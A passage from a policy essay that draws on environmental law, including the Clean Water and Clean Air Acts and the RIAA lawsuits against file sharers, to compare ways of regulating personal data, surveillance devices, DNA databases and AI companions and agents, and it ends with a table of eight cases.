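To set a charge, regulators need a unit to count and a rough estimate of the harm each unit does. Ben-Shahar proposes a small tax on collecting personal data, which would at least make companies consider whether they need it. Google's old Location History recorded a position about every two minutes, or 262,800 times a year. At a thousandth of a cent per record, the tax would be $2.63 per user a year, or about $1.3 billion for 500 million users. Recording once an hour would cut the total to about $44 million. Most travel diaries would be nearly as useful with hourly records, so even this tiny tax might have prevented most of the data from being collected.

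The tax in this example is the same for data about a visit to an abortion clinic as for data about an hour in a car park. Ben-Shahar would charge more for sensitive data, but he admits that much of the harm, such as a distorted election, is hard to price.

He would also prefer to tax users, since they expose other people. A Facebook user with 1,000 friends would pay more than one with 100. This is logical but could be unfair in practice. He notes that some American broadband plans cost roughly twice as much without data collection, so people who can't afford the private plan would pay the tax.

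Ben-Shahar rejects the popular idea that companies should pay people for their data, because the company and the user cause the harm together, and a payment between them does nothing for anyone else. Viljoen, in *Democratic Data*, similarly criticizes proposals to give individuals more control or more money. These proposals don't account for the fact that companies value data largely for what it reveals about how people relate to one another.

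Education works when the people who learn about a risk are the ones who face it and can easily act on what they learn. It can help a student decide which party photographs to post, and it may have persuaded some OpenClaw owners to take their agents off the public internet. But people seldom act on warnings that come after the damage is done. In a 2014 survey that Ben-Shahar cites, the most common response to a data breach notice was to do nothing. He considers this fairly rational because banks usually cover fraud losses.

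### Pipes, fields and exhausts

The Clean Water Act of 1972 required factories and sewage plants to get a permit for each pipe that discharged waste into American waters. An inspector could find the pipe, measure what came out and fine its owner. Rain also washes fertiliser and manure off thousands of fields, and the Act left most of this runoff to state programmes that rely heavily on voluntary measures. Discharges from pipes fell considerably, and the Environmental Protection Agency now describes runoff and other scattered sources as the leading remaining cause of water quality problems. This is partly because runoff is hard to measure and partly because Congress chose to exempt most farm runoff from permits. Farmers had political influence, as did the businesses that escaped the Privacy Act.

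Private individuals are also scattered polluters, and the law professor Michael Vandenbergh's article *From Smokestack to SUV* (2004) treated them as people environmental law might have to regulate. Vandenbergh (2005) reported that, after more than 30 years of rules aimed largely at industry, individuals were the largest source of dioxins in the United States and contributed almost a third of the emissions that form ozone.

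A growing share of harm from users can be a sign that rules on a central actor worked, so these figures don't show that the rules on industry failed. Suppose industry emits 80 tonnes of a pollutant and households emit 20. If a law cuts industry's emissions to 20 tonnes, the households' share rises from 20% to 50%, although they emit no more than before and total emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 40. Likewise, if limits on police surveillance succeed, companies and neighbours will account for a larger share of the surveillance that remains.

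A government can reduce pollution from millions of people without supervising most of them, as the United States did with cars. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required manufacturers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90%, and from 1975 most new models had catalytic converters. According to the EPA, new cars are now roughly 99% cleaner for common pollutants than 1970 models. Americans drive almost three times as many miles as they did then, so if every car on the road were new, total emissions would be about 3% of their 1970 level (3 × 1%).

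Drivers could still get round the rule. Leaded petrol was cheaper than unleaded but ruined the converters, so the EPA also required new cars to have filler necks too narrow for the nozzles on leaded pumps. Some drivers widened the opening, but most didn't, and the problem disappeared once leaded petrol was off the market. Some households might similarly switch their doorbell microphones back on, but the rule could still protect most passers-by without stopping every owner.

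Legal scholars have applied ideas from environmental law to privacy since at least Hirsch's *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006). According to Ben-Shahar, Hirsch wanted companies to report each year how much data they had released, and to find their own ways of meeting official goals. Froomkin's *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015) proposes that anyone planning mass surveillance in public spaces first publish a study of its effects, like the environmental impact statements that American agencies write before building a dam. Opponents could sue over a careless study and delay the project. The requirement would suit a city about to join Flock's network, because councillors would learn beforehand how many other departments could search its data, but it would be absurd for a single doorbell camera.

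Some environmental policy tools don't work for data. A tanker's owner can clean up at least part of an oil spill, but nobody can recover data that strangers have copied. Governments reduced acid rain by letting power stations trade a limited number of pollution permits. Ben-Shahar thinks this would fail for data, partly because almost any company can collect it. Trading could also make the public less safe, because a company allowed to hold people's locations could buy another company's permit to hold their medical searches and combine the two.

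### Suing 30,000 music fans

The American record industry tried to enforce copyright directly against users. On 8 September 2003 it sued 261 people for sharing songs over peer-to-peer networks, which let users copy files from one another's computers. Over the next five years it sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, including children and grandparents, according to EFF's *RIAA v. The People*. Many settled for thousands of dollars. Jammie Thomas went to trial, lost in 2007 and owed $222,000 for 24 songs, according to *Year in Review* (2008). The judge then ordered a new trial, and the case went on for years.

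IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) reports that the industry called its lawsuits a strong deterrent. EFF's lawyer Fred von Lohmann replied that they had surely deterred some people, but that file sharing had kept growing throughout the campaign. EFF wasn't neutral, since it defended makers of file-sharing software, but the Benton Institute's *File Sharing Lawsuits at a Crossroads, After 5 Years of RIAA Litigation* also describes billions of songs being shared each year. The industry's best evidence came early in the campaign, when Pew surveys found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Some people had probably stopped downloading, but others may have continued without admitting it to pollsters.

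The risk to each user was small. Suppose 20 million Americans shared files and each defendant paid $4,000. With about 6,000 people sued a year, a user's annual risk was 1 in 3,300 and the expected cost was $1.20, about the price of one legal download. A higher penalty makes the few people caught look like victims, as the $222,000 penalty for 24 songs did, while catching a larger share of users requires watching many more people.

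In December 2008 the recording industry said it would stop filing new lawsuits against individuals. Two later changes probably did more than the lawsuits to reduce file sharing. In 2010 a court ordered LimeWire, then the most popular file-sharing program in the United States, to shut down. The market research firm NPD estimated that the share of American internet users who got music from peer-to-peer services fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010. Legal streaming services then offered nearly all music at a low price or with advertisements. In NPD's survey for 2012, 40% of those who had shared files the year before said they had stopped or cut back, and nearly half of these gave streaming as the main reason.

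People who already want a product will look for a replacement if the law removes it. Courts shut down Napster in 2001, but its users moved to Kazaa and other services because no legal alternative was as convenient. Google's on-device Timeline is a good replacement for Location History because users still get their travel diary. A ban on AI companions for lonely teenagers would give them no similar replacement, so some would probably move to software that no company supervises.

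### Leaving it to users, or punishing only misuse

In *The Pursuit of Privacy in a World Where Information Control Is Failing* (2013), Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues against most new privacy regulation of private actors. His argument doesn't cover limits on government. He writes that people disagree about what privacy is, and that even an agreed rule would be hard to enforce because so many people can copy information across borders in seconds and volunteer so much of it themselves. He prefers education, tools that let people protect themselves, and targeted enforcement of existing law, including the FTC's powers against deception. He also warns that a right to control information about oneself can become a right to silence others, including journalists.

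Thierer gives examples of attempts at control that failed. One voluntary scheme asked websites to label their own content so that filters could block pornography, but so few sites did so that a filter had to block nearly the whole web or let nearly everything through. Congress passed a law against spam in 2003, but by one estimate 89% of all email in 2010 was still spam.

His case is strongest for information that is already public, but most of the remedies in the eight cases act before anyone has a copy to spread. Spam became tolerable for most people mainly because a few large email companies filtered it, and recipients didn't have to learn much. Self-help does least for bystanders, because a courier can't adjust the settings on a customer's doorbell. Maciej Cegłowski's essay *The New Wilderness* similarly points out that telling people to "vote with their wallet" could not have fixed leaded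 petrol or burning rivers. The free speech objection is harder to answer, and it is a good reason to regulate devices and databases before regulating what people say about one another.

Benjamin Wittes, a legal writer, wants the law to concentrate on misuse of personal data. In Brookings' *Databuse* (2011), he observes that people happily let a bank study their card payments for signs of fraud, and object only when someone uses their data against them. He would therefore worry less about advertising or the government's collection of airline reservations, and more about identity theft and stalking. This would direct effort to people who have suffered real losses, and allow useful applications that nobody planned when the data were collected, such as tracking epidemics through web searches.

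Wittes's definition of "databuse" also covers harmful collection and negligent handling, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. But he looks for a tangible harm, and by the time one appears it can be too late to act. A rule on proper use would not have stopped the person who copied 23andMe's profiles, and a bankruptcy can give honestly collected data to a new owner with other plans. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) raises another problem. Cameras and sensors on doorbells, glasses and watches intrude a little at a time, and no single intrusion may do enough harm to count, even if together they leave people with few places where nobody is recording. Wittes's definition also excludes uses a person knowingly agreed to, so it offers little to a tenant who shows a landlord her AI reference because withholding it would look bad.

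For information that is useful and not very sensitive, punishing misuse is probably enough. Limits on collection are worth their drawbacks when the data would be dangerous in the wrong hands and impossible to get back, as with DNA or years of location records.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Rules on intermediaries may strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Ben-Shahar notes that large firms absorb the cost of complying with privacy law more easily than small ones, and suggests stricter rules for the largest databases. Liability can also make companies too cautious. American copyright law protects a website from damages if it promptly removes material after a complaint. Damages can reach $150,000 per song, so ignoring a complaint that a website thinks is only 5% likely to be valid could cost it an expected $7,500, while deleting a lawful post costs it almost nothing.

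A company that can change every device can also do so for the police. Zittrain discussed a case in which the FBI had a company switch on the microphone of its in-car emergency system so that agents could listen to the passengers. A federal appeals court ruled against the FBI in 2003, mainly because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service. The court might have allowed it if the service had kept working.

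This objection applies much more to some rules than to others. Requiring a chatbot company to detect suicidal users, or a server host to check its customers' agents, gives the company a reason to watch people. A company has less to watch if it must delete old records, keep customers' data separate or store data on the user's device. Where both kinds of rule would work, limiting data is safer. Detection may be unavoidable for companion chatbots, since a company can't direct someone in crisis to a crisis line without knowing they need it.

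### The eight cases compared

| Case | Actor the rules had in view | Main route of harm | Intermediary | Best-fitting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Center and Privacy Act | Federal agencies | Pooling | Credit bureaus and other private record-keepers | Limits on collection and use for agencies and companies |
| Phone location records | Police | Pooling | Google, app makers, data brokers | Storage on the device, with a warrant rule that covers purchases |
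| Doorbells and plate readers | Police; in Europe, householders too | Bystander harm and pooling | Ring, Flock | Defaults that keep customers' data separate, with warrants for wide searches |
| Consumer DNA databases | Police | Bystander harm through pooling | Testing companies, genealogy sites | Limits on who can search and how many relatives they see |
| AI companions | Companion companies | User harm | The company, unless the chatbot runs on the user's device | Design rules |
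| Personal AI agents | Businesses that supply or use AI | User and bystander harm | Server hosts, skill marketplaces, model suppliers | Safe defaults, backed by checks at hosts and marketplaces |
| AI assistants and wearables | Government, and medical bodies for health data | Pooling and pressure to join | OpenAI, Meta and similar companies | Limits on storage and on recipients |
| Frontier AI laws | A few large developers | Mostly the developer's own conduct, or one disastrous misuse | The developer | Audits and incident reports |

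Frontier AI fits the table worst because the four routes describe harm that comes from people choosing a product, and the break-ins during company tests didn't come from such choices. The classic tools suit this case well because the developers are few, known and rich enough to fine.

License plate readers are a difficult case because many of the buyers are police departments. A warrant rule would cover a deputy in Tulsa but not a homeowners' association, while a rule on Flock's default settings would cover both.

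DNA could be classed as either bystander harm or pooling, and the choice affects the remedy. Limiting searches of the pool protects all relatives without asking any of them for consent. If bystander harm were the whole problem, requiring relatives' consent might seem natural, but a person with 200 detectable relatives would need to be consulted 200 times.

Personal agents have several intermediaries, none of which controls the whole product, so regulating them is more like regulating farm runoff than car exhaust. If most people eventually use agents from a few large companies, the market will become more like the car industry, and one design rule could cover most agents.
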